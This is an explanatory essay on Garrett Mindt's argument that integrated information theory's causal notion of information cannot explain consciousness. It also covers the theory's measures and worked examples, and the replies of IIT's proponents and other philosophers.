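# Garrett Mindt's objection to the notion of information in integrated information theory

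## What does integrated information theory mean by "information"?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004 and has revised several times with a group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Its central claim is that a conscious experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects within a physical system. According to IIT, the amount of consciousness is the amount of "integrated information" in that structure, written Φ. Tononi's group intends the theory to cover any physical system, and gives a mathematical procedure for working out, in principle, whether a system is conscious, how conscious it is, and in what way.

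In 2017 the philosopher Garrett Mindt argued in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* that information in IIT's sense cannot explain why a system has any experience at all. The paper was reprinted as the first chapter of Mindt's doctoral dissertation, *Reducing Uncertainty* (Mindt, 2019). IIT's sense of "information" differs from both the everyday sense and the one communication engineers use.

Mindt's objection draws on what the philosopher David Chalmers in 1995 called the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why any experience accompanies the physical processes in a brain. Neuroscience may well explain how a brain directs attention or controls behaviour, but it seems that one could have all those explanations and still not know why it feels like something to be the creature with that brain.

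### From experience to cause and effect

In IIT, the first step is to list what is true of every experience, and the second is to work out what a physical system would have to be like to match. Most theories of consciousness start instead with the brain and try to identify which of its processes give rise to experience. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026), a review from outside Tononi's group, describes IIT's approach as taking on the hard problem "backwards".

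*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version of the theory and lists six properties of experience as axioms. A property qualifies only if nobody can conceive of an experience without it. Space, the flow of time and a sense of self do not qualify, because people can conceive of experiences that lack them and apparently can have such experiences in dreams, meditation or drug states.

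IIT then pairs each of its six axioms with a physical counterpart, called a postulate. Existing physically here requires only that a thing can "take and make a difference", meaning that something can change its state and its state can change something else. IIT calls this capacity cause–effect power. An investigator assesses it by setting the system's units to each possible state and recording what follows.

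| Property | Axiom: every experience... | Postulate: the system's cause–effect power... |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | must be there at all: its units take and make a difference |
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | must act within the system itself |
| Integration | is one whole, irreducible to separate experiences | must belong to the units as a whole, irreducible to separate groups of them |
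| Exclusion | is definite: it has this content, no less and no more | must belong to one definite set of units |
| Composition | has structure: distinctions and the relations that bind them | must have structure: subsets of units with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

The remaining axiom and postulate concern information. The axiom is "Experience is specific: it is this one." Someone who wakes in a white-walled bedroom has that experience and not a generic one. According to the postulate, the physical system's cause–effect power "must be specific", which means that the system "must be in this state and select this cause–effect state". Its present state has to single out one cause from all the states it might have come from and one effect from all the states it might go to. Barrett and colleagues explain the axiom as meaning that the occurrence of one experience rules out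 the others that the same physical system could have supported.

Mindt wrote about an earlier version of the theory, IIT 3.0, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) set out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. Under its information axiom, an experience is informative because it differs in its particular way from other possible experiences. Even an experience of pure darkness is what it is because it differs from an immense number of others. Version 4.0 dropped this comparison from the axiom's wording and replaced much of the mathematics, but Albantakis and colleagues describe the main tenets as unchanged. Both versions treat information as causal.

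IIT moves from its postulates to a claim called the explanatory identity, which holds that every property of an experience is a property of the system's cause–effect structure, and vice versa, "with no additional ingredients". (The 2014 version's term for this structure was "maximally irreducible conceptual structure".) Albantakis and colleagues say this is an identity, not a correspondence between two separate things. They call the step from axioms to postulates an "inference to a good explanation", and on that basis they propose the identity without claiming to have deduced it.

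The most developed application concerns the feeling of space. In a flat grid of units, each linked to its neighbours, a connected patch contributes to the cause–effect structure because splitting it would lose information about what happens next. A scattered set of units contributes nothing as a set. Barrett and colleagues explain that the overlaps among connected patches have the same pattern as the overlaps among the spots a person can pick out in their visual field, and IIT identifies one pattern with the other. If this works, it explains why an experience feels extended and not some other way, but it leaves open why the grid should have an experience at all, which is the question Mindt raised.

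### Dice, differences and mechanisms

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication dealt with an engineering problem. A telephone or telegraph has to work for whichever message the sender picks, and the designer cannot know in advance which that will be. Shannon wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant" to this problem. The solution depends on how many messages were possible and how probable each one was.

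Mindt illustrates this with dice. A six-sided die has six equally likely outcomes, so a throw removes log₂ 6, or about 2.58, bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A throw of a twenty-sided die removes more uncertainty and so yields more information, log₂ 20 or about 4.32 bits. The same approach applies to pairs of variables, whose mutual information is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

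The anthropologist Gregory Bateson offered a different definition in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), where he called a unit of information a "difference which makes a difference". Mindt takes this to mean that one system conveys information to another if a change in the first can cause a change in the second. If a die rolls under the sofa and nobody sees it land, its outcome still has 2.58 bits of information by Shannon's measure, but by Bateson's definition it conveys none until it changes something.

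IIT's notion of information is close to Bateson's, and Oizumi and colleagues use nearly the same phrase, "differences that make a difference". They add two restrictions. The difference must be made to the system itself, regardless of what an outside observer could learn from it. A unit must also both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it. If a unit receives signals from the rest of the system but sends none back, an observer could infer the system's past from it, yet it generates no information in IIT's sense because it has no effect on the system. A unit that sends signals to the system but receives them only from outside also generates no information. Mindt takes the definition he criticizes from Tononi and Koch (2015), who appeal in *Consciousness* to the word's etymology. To inform is to give form, and a system does so by specifying, through its causal powers, one form in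 a space of possibilities.

An example from the 2014 paper shows what "specifying" means. Unit A is a logic gate that switches on only if all three of its inputs were on. Three inputs have eight possible joint states. If A is on now, only one of the eight could have caused it. If A is off, seven remain possible, so A's state constrains the past very little. If noise replaces the connections, all eight stay equally likely and A specifies nothing. The theory uses "information" to mean how far a mechanism, in its present state, narrows down the past and future states of its own system, whether or not anyone sends a message or learns anything.

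### The measure

IIT 4.0 puts a number on this narrowing-down. On the effect side, Albantakis and colleagues define the intrinsic information that a system in current state *s* specifies about a possible next state *e* as

**intrinsic information = p(*e* given *s*) × log₂ [ p(*e* given *s*) / p(*e*) ]**

and Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2022), in *System Integrated Information*, use the same formula. Here p(*e* given *s*) is the probability that *e* follows when an experimenter puts the system into *s*. The plain p(*e*) is the probability of *e* when the current state is unconstrained: the average over all possible current states, each with equal weight. The equal weighting is deliberate. How often the system really visits a given state is something an observer would have to record, and the measure should depend only on the system's own mechanisms.

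The logarithm is positive when being in *s* makes *e* more likely than chance. The factor in front of it lowers the total when other next states are also fairly probable. The system "selects" the *e* with the highest value. A corresponding formula applies to causes.

Take a single unit with two states, on and off. At each step it copies its present state with probability 0.75 and flips with probability 0.25. Suppose it is on. With the current state unconstrained, the next state is on or off with probability 0.5 each, so the two candidates come out as follows:

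- on: 0.75 × log₂(0.75/0.5) = 0.75 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.44
- off: 0.25 × log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25

The selected state is "on", and its intrinsic information is about 0.44 bits. (IIT 4.0 calls this unit of measurement the "ibit" because each value in bits is weighted by a probability.) Shannon's mutual information between the unit's present and next states, if on and off are equally likely at first, is the sum of the two lines, about 0.19 bits. Both measures here use the same probabilities and logarithms, but mutual information averages over all possible next states, whereas intrinsic information keeps only the term for the selected state. Both would equal 1 bit if the unit copied perfectly and zero if it behaved like a fair coin.

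Shannon information and IIT's causal measure differ more when two units are correlated but neither affects the other. *Shannon information and integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) gives an example in which units A and B both take their input from a third unit, X. Suppose, for illustration, that X is on or off with equal probability and that A and B each copy it exactly. A and B then always agree, so reading A removes all uncertainty about B, and the two share one bit of Shannon information. If we instead switch A on ourselves, the probability that B is on remains 0.5. The ratio inside the logarithm is then 1, so the causal measure between A and B is zero. Holding X fixed, as IIT does with units outside the system under study, gives the same result, because X then determines B's state whatever happens to A.

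The point does not depend on any view about consciousness. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) make it in a statistics paper, *Quantifying causal influences*, where they reject mutual information as a general measure of causal strength because a common cause can produce it between two variables that have no causal link. But where X influences Y and nothing else connects them, they hold that the strength of the influence should equal the mutual information. Shannon's mathematics can therefore measure causal influence if the probabilities come from interventions. IIT's notion of information is causal because it requires such probabilities, and intrinsic because it counts only causes and effects inside the system. It is still calculated from a table of probabilities for passing from one state to another. Albantakis and colleagues say that intrinsic physical properties and laws of nature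 have no additional role in the analysis.

To calculate integrated information, IIT divides the system into parts and replaces the connections between them with noise. It then applies the same formula, with the selected state's probability in the divided system in place of p(*e*). The result is the intrinsic information that the division destroys. IIT uses the division that destroys the least, relative to the most it could have destroyed. In version 4.0 this loss, calculated for the system as a whole, determines which set of units is conscious. Φ is the sum of similar values across all the distinctions and relations in the cause–effect structure. This notion of information has an exact meaning for toy units like these, but nobody has computed Φ for a real physical system, and Barrett and colleagues argue that it is not even well defined for one.

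Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) recently revised the formula, even for toy units, in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, which had circulated as a preprint since October 2025. The revision targets the unit that copies its own state perfectly, which gets the top score of 1 bit under the 2023 formula. An experimenter can switch such a unit on and off and see that its state matters. Without intervention, however, a unit that is on stays on forever. They argue that it therefore has no alternatives from its own perspective, and so cannot make a difference to itself.

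Mayner and colleagues add a second requirement, that a system must also make a repertoire of alternative states available to itself. They measure this "intrinsic differentiation" as −log₂ p(*e* given *s*), which is zero when the next state is certain. They rename the older quantity "intrinsic specification" and define intrinsic information as the smaller of the two. For the unit that copies with probability 0.75, specification is 0.439 and differentiation is 0.415, so its score falls from the first figure to the second. The perfect copier's score falls from 1 to 0. A unit of this kind scores highest, at 0.427, when it copies with a probability of about 0.744. Mayner and colleagues allow that a nearly deterministic system can still score well above zero, because many fine-grained states can realise the same coarse-grained one, and a system may have alternatives at the coarser level that it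 almost entirely lacks at the finer.

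## What does Mindt's 2017 paper argue?

In *The Problem with the 'Information' in Integrated Information Theory* (2017), Mindt argues that IIT's causal notion of information cannot explain experience. Mindt takes the definition as Tononi and Koch state it, agrees that it is not Shannon's, and in the abstract calls the notion "purely structural-dynamical". Before making this argument, Mindt notes that the word "information" is ambiguous. People use it for whatever gives someone meaning or understanding (a semantic sense), and also for the way signals pass through a system, whatever they mean (a syntactic sense). But Mindt does not accuse IIT of equivocation, which here would mean using "information" in Shannon's sense at one point in an argument and in the causal sense at another, so that the conclusion does not follow.

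Mindt judges IIT by whether it can solve the hard problem. That seems fair, since two of IIT's proponents, Tononi and Koch, raise the problem themselves and suggest that it may become "less hard" if one starts from consciousness and works towards the brain.

### The structure and dynamics argument

The main argument has four steps:

1. In IIT, information is differentiation: the elements of a system, through their causes and effects, single out one state from the alternatives.
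2. Differentiation of this kind consists entirely of structure and dynamics.
3. Facts about structure and dynamics do not entail any facts about experience.
4. IIT therefore has no good grounds for saying that an experience is identical to a cause–effect structure.

Mindt explains differentiation by comparing the view of the Hungarian Parliament from the Chain Bridge in Budapest with the view of the Shard from Tower Bridge in London. A brain that can have either experience must be able to tell the two scenes apart, and to tell each from a vast number of others. It does this through neurons that fire in different places and at different times, and change what other neurons do next. Mindt classifies the arrangement in space and time as structure and the changes as dynamics. This classification looks right, at least for the mathematics, because the table of probabilities behind IIT's calculations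 contains only structure and dynamics.

The claim that structure and dynamics do not entail experience comes from David Chalmers. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, Chalmers (2002) begins with physics, which describes particles and fields by where they are, what states they can be in, and how those states affect one another. Even mass and charge are described this way. Chalmers argues that one can deduce only more structure and dynamics from such a description. Chemistry follows from physics and biology from chemistry, often in surprising ways, but each adds only further arrangements or patterns of behaviour.

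Chalmers holds that truths about consciousness are of a different kind. The best-known illustration is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision and can reason perfectly, yet she seems not to know what it is like to see red.

One of Chalmers's points bears directly on IIT, although he does not mention the theory. Experiences have structure: a visual scene has parts, and some colours resemble each other more than others do. Chalmers argues that a theory cannot explain consciousness by matching this structure to a physical one, which is roughly what IIT attempts in its account of how space feels. He says the structure of experience is "distinctively phenomenal", meaning that it consists of relations among felt qualities, and that one can conceive of any formal structure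 without it. If he is right, even a perfect match would establish only a correspondence. His argument treats what people can conceive as a guide to what physical facts entail, which many materialists would not accept.

Chalmers counts truths about space and time as structural, but later defines spatial and temporal terms by their role in causing experiences of space and time. Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers argue that together these positions make his premise about structure and consciousness trivially false. Roelofs replies in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space* that a small, well-motivated change to the premise avoids this result.

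Mindt argues that experience may "arise from integrated information states", but that those states do not entail it. On this account, IIT's mistake is the step from saying that experience arises from integrated information to saying that it *is* integrated information.

Mindt states his conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. He writes in one place that IIT "has yet to provide a convincing reason" for the identity, and in another that there "cannot be an identity". His argument supports only the weaker form. Chalmers himself describes a position, type-B materialism, on which experience is physical even though nobody can deduce it from physical facts. Chalmers has further arguments against that position, but Mindt does not use them, and says that a gap in what we can know would be serious enough for IIT.

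### Why water is different

Mindt reinforces the case with the explanatory gap argument, which the philosopher Joseph Levine introduced in 1983. Chalmers's version concerns physical accounts in general. Mindt puts IIT in their place:

- IIT explains structure and function at most.
- An explanation of structure and function is not enough to explain consciousness.
- So IIT cannot explain consciousness.

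In this argument, Chalmers uses "structures" to mean arrangements in space and time, and "functions" to mean causal roles in producing a system's behaviour. Mindt argues that IIT's cause–effect structures count as functions because they limit which states a system can go into, and that the whole space of possible states counts as structure.

This argument fits IIT only loosely. IIT's space of possible states is abstract, and under the theory two systems can perform the same functions while only one of them is conscious, so IIT does not explain consciousness by its role in behaviour. The structure and dynamics argument is the better of Mindt's two because it avoids this problem, since Chalmers there uses "structure" to cover abstract spaces of states as well.

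The explanatory gap argument adds a comparison with water. Once we know that water is H₂O, Mindt says, an account of structure and function tells us everything we wanted to know about it, including when it freezes and boils. Nobody still asks why H₂O should be accompanied by water. Chalmers goes further and argues that someone with a complete physical description of the world could deduce that water is H₂O. If an experience were a cause–effect structure in the same sense, an account of the structure should leave just as little unexplained. Mindt thinks it plainly fails to explain why the structure feels like anything.

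A defender of IIT might object that the theory starts from experience, not from a definition of information, so a flawed definition would not refute it. Mindt replies that an identity "should cut both ways". If an experience and a cause–effect structure are identical, it should be possible to start with IIT's postulates and arrive at its axioms, but Mindt does not see how the postulates' "austere physical language" would allow this.

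Tononi and Koch want to avoid this direction. They write that explaining how a brain could give rise to experience may be "almost impossible" for anyone who starts from the brain. So both sides agree that the derivation is missing, but they disagree about whether IIT needs one. A defender can say that an identity claim states what something is, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can derive one description from the other. Chalmers's answer is that science does not ordinarily rest on identities that nobody could derive even from complete physical knowledge, and that a materialist who accepts one for consciousness has given up on explaining consciousness the way biologists explain genes. How serious this is for IIT depends on how much its proponents want the identity to explain.

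Mindt also suggests that the problem could extend to IIT's other axioms and postulates, because IIT defines them in terms of information. That description is not quite accurate, since the composition postulate, as Mindt quotes it, mentions cause–effect power and not information. But cause–effect power is also a matter of structure and dynamics, so the same objection would apply to it directly.

### Measuring from outside

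Philosophers who write about information usually contrast syntax with semantics. Mindt replaces this contrast with "structure & dynamics vs. phenomenal", where "phenomenal" refers to what an experience is like. One reason is that a purely syntactic or mathematical description leaves out causation, which is central to IIT's definition. The other is that there may be more to experience than meaning, since it is not clear that seeing a colour or a shape has to involve any meaning.

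The old contrast fits IIT badly. In *What Does 'Information' Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, Lombardi and López (2018) point out that IIT's proponents say information "*is* meaning", but use "meaning" for a mechanism's causal role among the other mechanisms of the same system. In the traditional sense, a word's meaning depends at least partly on something outside language that the word refers to. A critic who asked how IIT's information gets its meaning would probably get an answer about causal roles, and would be no closer to asking about experience.

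Mindt then connects the new contrast to IIT's own distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic information. Syntax and semantics belong on the extrinsic side, with what an observer can measure or interpret. The organization of information within the system, and what that organization is like from the inside, belong on the intrinsic side. Mindt's most important claim here is that structure and dynamics cannot capture the intrinsic perspective, "since ultimately structure and dynamics can be quantified extrinsically". An experimenter can work out Φ without taking up the system's point of view. Without this claim, IIT's proponents could answer that their notion of information is already intrinsic.

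This step needs further argument. A doctor can measure a patient's temperature from outside, but the fever is still inside the patient. Similarly, Lombardi and López point out that an experimenter can intervene on a system from outside, but the causal link that the intervention reveals can lie wholly within the system.

Mindt needs a different claim, that no such measurement would show whether the system has a point of view at all. "Intrinsic" can mean that a cause and its effect both lie inside the system, or that there is something it is like to be the system. IIT's mathematics establishes the causal sense. Asking whether the experiential sense follows is the same as asking whether structure and dynamics entail experience. Mindt's most important step therefore relies on Chalmers's argument and cannot independently support it.

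### Searle and Cerullo

Mindt uses the new contrast to defend IIT against two earlier critics. The philosopher John Searle argued in a January 2013 review of a book by Koch that information depends on an observer. Electrons and galaxies would exist without anyone observing them, but Searle thought information was like a sonnet or a novel, which needs someone to recognize it as one. Explaining consciousness in terms of information would then be circular, because information would already require a conscious observer.

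Koch and Tononi replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books later that year. They agreed that Shannon information is relative to an observer and that consciousness is not. But they wrote that IIT uses a "novel, non-Shannonian notion of information" that is not relative to an observer. Mindt sides with them, arguing that Searle's objection works against an extrinsic notion of information, which IIT does not use.

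In a rejoinder printed with the letter, Searle quoted Tononi's 2008 statement that a binary photodiode, a light sensor with two states, has "exactly 1 bit of consciousness". Searle insisted that the information in a photodiode exists only for someone who knows what the device does. This repeats his charge without answering the reply, because whether one unit's state changes another's does not depend on anyone knowing about it.

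Searle's rejoinder ends with a better point, which he called the "deepest objection". Even if IIT had a definition of information that was independent of observers, and we could read off from a system's physics how much of it the system had, why should the system therefore feel anything? Mindt's objection, made four years later, is very similar but is framed in terms of structure and dynamics. Mindt discusses only Searle's charge about observers, and so presents Searle as further from the 2017 argument than he was.

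Michael Cerullo had made a related criticism in 2011, arguing that a theory of information like Shannon's cannot connect information with the causal properties of the brain, and that a theory would need semantic concepts to do so. Mindt says that Cerullo would probably be right if IIT used Shannon's notion of information, but that the criticism does not apply because IIT's notion is causal.

That verdict is a little unfair to Cerullo, who was writing before the 2014 version of the theory. In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) quotes a 2008 account in which Tononi introduces information as "reduction of uncertainty" and says that there is more of it when a system rules out more alternatives. A reader could reasonably think of Shannon information. Mindt's correction holds for the version set out by Oizumi and colleagues in 2014 and for later ones.

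### Split brains and an invented rival

IIT's proponents say that the theory also makes testable predictions. For example, Tononi and colleagues predicted in a 2016 paper that consciousness should split in two if the conscious system in a brain splits into two separate systems. Surgeons have produced something like this in "split-brain" patients by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres.

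Mindt grants, for the sake of argument, that experiments confirm the split-brain prediction. Researchers would then know that consciousness divides when integrated information does, but not why integrated information comes with any experience. Chalmers (1995) had already put the integration of information among the easy problems, which scientists can solve by finding the mechanism that performs the function. On this view, confirming the prediction would be progress on an easy problem.

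Mindt also borrows an argument from Cerullo, who invented a rival theory, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, to test how much such predictions are worth. According to this theory, consciousness is information travelling in feedback loops. Cerullo deliberately modelled its measure, Omicron, on Φ. Omicron is the circulation in the whole system minus the circulation in a minimal partition of it. Each hemisphere contains many loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain, so the theory predicts two conscious systems after the cut.

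Like IIT, Cerullo's theory can also explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness, even though it holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. According to IIT, the cerebellum's modules lack the sideways connections needed to integrate information, while Cerullo argues that information cannot circulate without those connections.

Cerullo calls the rival theory trivial and concludes that these predictions give IIT no special support. That seems right for these two cases, though Cerullo built the rival to fit known results, and a new experiment might separate loops from integration. If it did and the result favoured IIT, Cerullo's complaint would be much weaker, since it concerns what evidence favours IIT over its competitors. Mindt's objection would remain, because a better record of predictions would not explain why the thing that IIT measures should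 feel like anything.

### The hard problem of information

Mindt ends by restating Chalmers's question as the "hard problem of information", the problem of why any experience accompanies the informational processes in a brain. An information-based theory would have to explain, without relying purely on structure and dynamics, why some ways of organizing information produce experience and others, such as those in a laptop, produce none. Mindt thinks every theory that treats consciousness as a matter of information faces this problem.

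Chalmers aimed the argument at physical accounts of every kind, including those that never mention information. If it works, it works equally well against a theory about brain rhythms or chemistry. So it is odd that Mindt blames IIT's definition of information in particular and recommends changing that definition while keeping the rest of the theory.

In a footnote, Mindt mentions two candidates for a better definition of information and has doubts about both. One is Chalmers's 1996 suggestion that information has a physical aspect and a phenomenal aspect. The other is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's general definition, on which information is, roughly, well-formed and meaningful data. Mindt expects Floridi's definition to run into the old difficulties about meaning, and doubts that it would bridge the gap between structure and experience either.

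In another footnote, Mindt considers reading IIT as a form of emergentism, on which certain physical systems give rise to experience as a new property. Mindt answers that the link between integration and experience would then be a brute fact of nature, and IIT would no longer explain consciousness in any useful sense.

The advice to revise the definition faces the same difficulty. If experimenters can calculate the new quantity by intervening on a system and recording what happens, it also consists of structure and dynamics, and Mindt's argument applies to it. If the new definition includes a phenomenal side, as Chalmers's does, it avoids the argument by assuming experience from the start. Mindt wrote in 2017 that there was "no reason a more amenable notion of information cannot be developed", but the paper's premises provide such a reason. By the 2019 dissertation, Mindt was calling the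 paper "a conditional" and had begun to argue against those premises.

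## How have IIT's proponents, and later Mindt, replied?

IIT's developers do not seem to have published a reply that names Mindt's 2017 paper, though they have answered other critics who raised similar objections. Two philosophers outside the group, Olimpia Lombardi and Cristian López, answered Mindt by name. In 2021 Mindt, who had by then joined Tononi's department, gave up a central part of his argument.

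The replies address two charges. The first is that IIT equivocates between Shannon's notion of information and a causal one. The second, Mindt's own, is that even the causal notion cannot explain experience. IIT's defenders answer the first charge well by saying that information in IIT is entirely causal. But Mindt's argument already assumes this, so their answer does not address his objection.

### Messages and meanings

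Searle and Cerullo both read IIT as relying on something like Shannon information. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2022) made a related charge in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*. They argued that Φ measures how effectively a network transfers information among its parts, and that IIT mistakes this for consciousness. They accuse IIT of misidentifying what Φ measures rather than of using a word in two senses, but both charges imply that IIT uses a quantity suited to communication for a purpose it cannot serve.

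In the same exchange, Tononi, Boly and colleagues (2022), in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured*, answered that IIT's account of experience has "nothing to do with" information transfer. An odd consequence of the theory, noted by Barrett and colleagues, supports them. A large enough grid of logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ even when every gate is inactive and, if left alone, will stay inactive, so that no message travels through the grid. Merker and colleagues could respond that Φ measures a network's capacity for transfer, not how much transfer occurs. The dispute would then be mostly about what to call a set of causal dependencies, and resolving it would not settle whether those dependencies amount to experience.

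In another commentary, *To be or to know?*, Albantakis (2022) defended the information axiom, writing that it "merely asserts that experience is specific, not generic", and that critics should not "over-psychologize" it. In particular, the axiom does not require "access", meaning the ability to use or report what one experiences. Someone who dreams of a white wall and immediately forgets it has still had that specific experience, even without comparing it with anything or telling anyone.

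Albantakis's reading is a good answer to Cerullo's complaint that part of the 2014 axiom "is not a part of phenomenology". People do not seem to notice an immense number of alternatives whenever they see something, and this reading does not require them to.

The everyday sense of "informative" is hard to avoid, though. Lopez and Montemayor (2025), in *The Integrated Information Theory Needs Attention*, take IIT to equate how specific and detailed an experience is with the amount of intrinsic information behind it. They object that perception seems more informative than dreaming or imagining, plausibly because it connects a person with their surroundings, and that IIT cannot explain this because it counts only causes and effects inside the system. If Albantakis is right, this objection doesn't count against the axiom, since a vague dream is as much "this one" as a vivid perception. It may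 still be a fair objection to the explanatory identity. If perception does feel more detailed than dreaming, IIT's proponents have to find the difference in the cause–effect structure.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi give the fullest reply to the charge of equivocation. They admit that the term "information" can be "a source of confusion" and contrast Shannon's notion with IIT's, postulate by postulate. Besides the difference between correlation and causation, three of their contrasts matter most here:

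- Mutual information describes two variables across all the states they might take. Integrated information belongs to a system in one particular state, and can change when the state does.
- Suppose one pair of units carries one bit of Shannon information and a second pair, with no connection to the first, carries another. An engineer counts two bits. IIT assigns zero integrated information to the two pairs taken as one system, because separating them destroys nothing.
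- Adding units to a channel never reduces its Shannon information. It can reduce integrated information, which is why IIT can pick out one definite set of units as the conscious one.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi give the example of Alice, who sees a house on fire and texts Bob. Shannon's theory deals only with encoding the text and getting it through a noisy channel. In their account, which they sum up as "the feeling is the meaning", the meaning is the cause–effect structure in Alice's brain as she sees the fire. Bob understands her only if his brain comes to specify a similar structure.

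These contrasts show that IIT's information is not Shannon's, but they don't address another ambiguity that the slogan points to. IIT's proponents call an experience specific because it feels one way rather than another, and call a physical system specific because its state selects one cause and one effect. They don't quite argue that the two must be the same because both are "specific" or both are "information", which would be equivocation. They offer the identity as a good explanation, so it depends on how much it explains rather than on the shared word, and Mindt disputes whether it explains experience.

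### A changing measure

It is unclear whether the charge of equivocation fits earlier versions of IIT better. Lopez and Montemayor write that the meaning of "information" in IIT "seems to have been changing since the first theory iteration", although they agree that it is now causal. Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the versions up to 2014. They say that in all of them information is intrinsic and causal, and is measured as a distance between two probability distributions over a system's possible past or future states, one given its actual present state and the other with its present state unconstrained.

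There is something to both descriptions, because the idea stayed much the same while the way of measuring the distance changed. Take again the unit that copies its own state with probability 0.75. Knowing its present state changes the probabilities of its two possible past states from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.25. The versions score this change differently:

- In 2008 David Balduzzi and Tononi used relative entropy, a standard quantity in Shannon's theory. It gives 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or about 0.19 bits.
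- In 2014 the theory used the "earth mover's distance", which is the least amount of probability one has to shift, multiplied by how far it has to go. Here one shifts 0.25 from one state to its neighbour, so the score is 0.25.
- In 2023 the theory kept only the term for the selected state, which gives about 0.44.

The 2008 score equals the Shannon mutual information between the unit's past and present states if on and off are equally likely. The 2004 version used mutual information directly, calculated after an experimenter drives one part of the system with random noise. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021), for example, goes back to the 2008 version for practical work and describes later versions as a departure from "standard information-theoretic practice".

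So the charge does fit the 2004 to 2008 versions of the theory better. They used Shannon's quantities, and Tononi introduced them in Shannon's terms. But even then the probabilities came from perturbing the system rather than observing it, so the formulas measured causal influence. A reader of the early papers could easily have been confused about the notion of information, but it is harder to find an argument in them that depends on that confusion.

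### Which comes first, information or causation?

If information in IIT means causal constraint, the theory needs an account of causation that does not depend on information. In 2014 Oizumi and colleagues wrote that IIT treats integrated information and causation "as one and the same thing". Matthew Baxendale and Mindt objected to this in a 2018 paper on the causal exclusion problem, which is that mental properties seem to have nothing left to cause if the brain's physical properties already bring about everything a person does. In a passage that Lombardi and López quote, Baxendale and Mindt call the response of IIT's proponents "damagingly circular", chiefly because it makes a system's causal properties identical with its informational ones. The theory would then explain causation in terms of information and information in terms of causation.

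Lombardi and López reach the same diagnosis by a different argument. If "information" and "causation" meant the same thing, they say, one word would be superfluous, and the theory might as well be called "integrated causation theory". They recommend starting with manipulation. Roughly, X causes Y if one can change Y by intervening on X, other conditions permitting. One can then use causation in this sense to say what information is. Baxendale and Mindt also recommend an interventionist account.

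This solves the problem, and IIT's proponents had already moved towards it. Lombardi and López note that in 2016 Tononi's group compared its procedure to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do-operator", which distinguishes setting a variable to a value from merely observing that it has that value. Nobody needs a prior notion of information to set a unit to "on" and record what happens next. For the same reason, Lopez and Montemayor are too harsh when they find a "painful tinge of circularity" in defining integrated information as the difference between the information in a whole and in its parts. The wording of the postulates does seem circular, but the formula isn't, because it takes only transition probabilities as input.

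Barrett and colleagues say that IIT's main quantities derive from "informational relationships" between a system's past, present and future states, and warn readers not to confuse the cause–effect structure with physical causal structure. The cause–effect structure records what the states of sets of neurons, including overlapping sets, imply about earlier and later states, whereas a wiring diagram shows which neurons act on which.

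Barrett and colleagues also think this notion of information may have to change again. The formulas require the probability of a system's next state given only its present state, but in many real systems, probably including brains, that probability also depends on earlier states. They suggest that the only solution may be to calculate everything from the geometry and topology of the system's current state, which would make causal mechanisms less central. Mindt's argument would apply to that version too, because geometry is a kind of structure.

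### Must a scientific theory derive experience?

Lombardi and López reply directly to Mindt on the hard problem, focusing on the demand that experience be derived from the physical postulates. They think this demand comes from an outdated philosophy of science, in which explaining something means deducing it from a more basic theory. They use Mindt's own comparison with water against the argument. Chemists cannot strictly deduce water's exact boiling point from its microstructure, and often infer the microstructure from properties such as boiling points. No one has fully reduced thermodynamics to the mechanics of particles either. Yet there is no "hard problem of temperature", and physicists go on using thermodynamics because it works.

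Lombardi and López are right that Mindt makes chemistry look tidier than it is. But their reply does not fully answer Chalmers's argument, which concerns what a perfect reasoner could deduce from a complete physical description of the world, not what chemists can deduce in practice. The boiling point of water is the temperature at which its molecules escape in a certain way. Even if deducing it is too difficult, that gives no reason to think it is a different kind of fact. Chalmers argues that experience is different in kind, and Lombardi and López do not address that argument.

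They also say that Mindt and others assess IIT as philosophy when it is a scientific theory with testable predictions. They make the same point about Cerullo's invented rival, since one can always construct a trivial theory that matches a successful one on some evidence. In their view, a rival would be serious only if it made quantitative predictions across many cases, and even then a tie between the two theories would be normal in science.

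This defence protects less of IIT than its proponents want. They say that an experience *is* a cause–effect structure, which goes well beyond predicting when people are conscious. Barrett and colleagues distinguish "strong IIT", the claim that consciousness is identical to physical structures based on intrinsic information, from "weak IIT", the search for measures of information that help explain and predict aspects of consciousness. Lombardi and López give good reasons for taking weak IIT seriously whatever one thinks of the hard problem. Mindt objected to the identity claim, so his objection does not apply to weak IIT.

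### Starting from experience

IIT's proponents usually keep the stronger ambition. They say the hard problem arises from starting with physical systems instead of experience. In his entry on IIT in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia (2015), Tononi accepts that nobody can infer the existence of consciousness from a physical system, and gives this as his reason for starting from experience.

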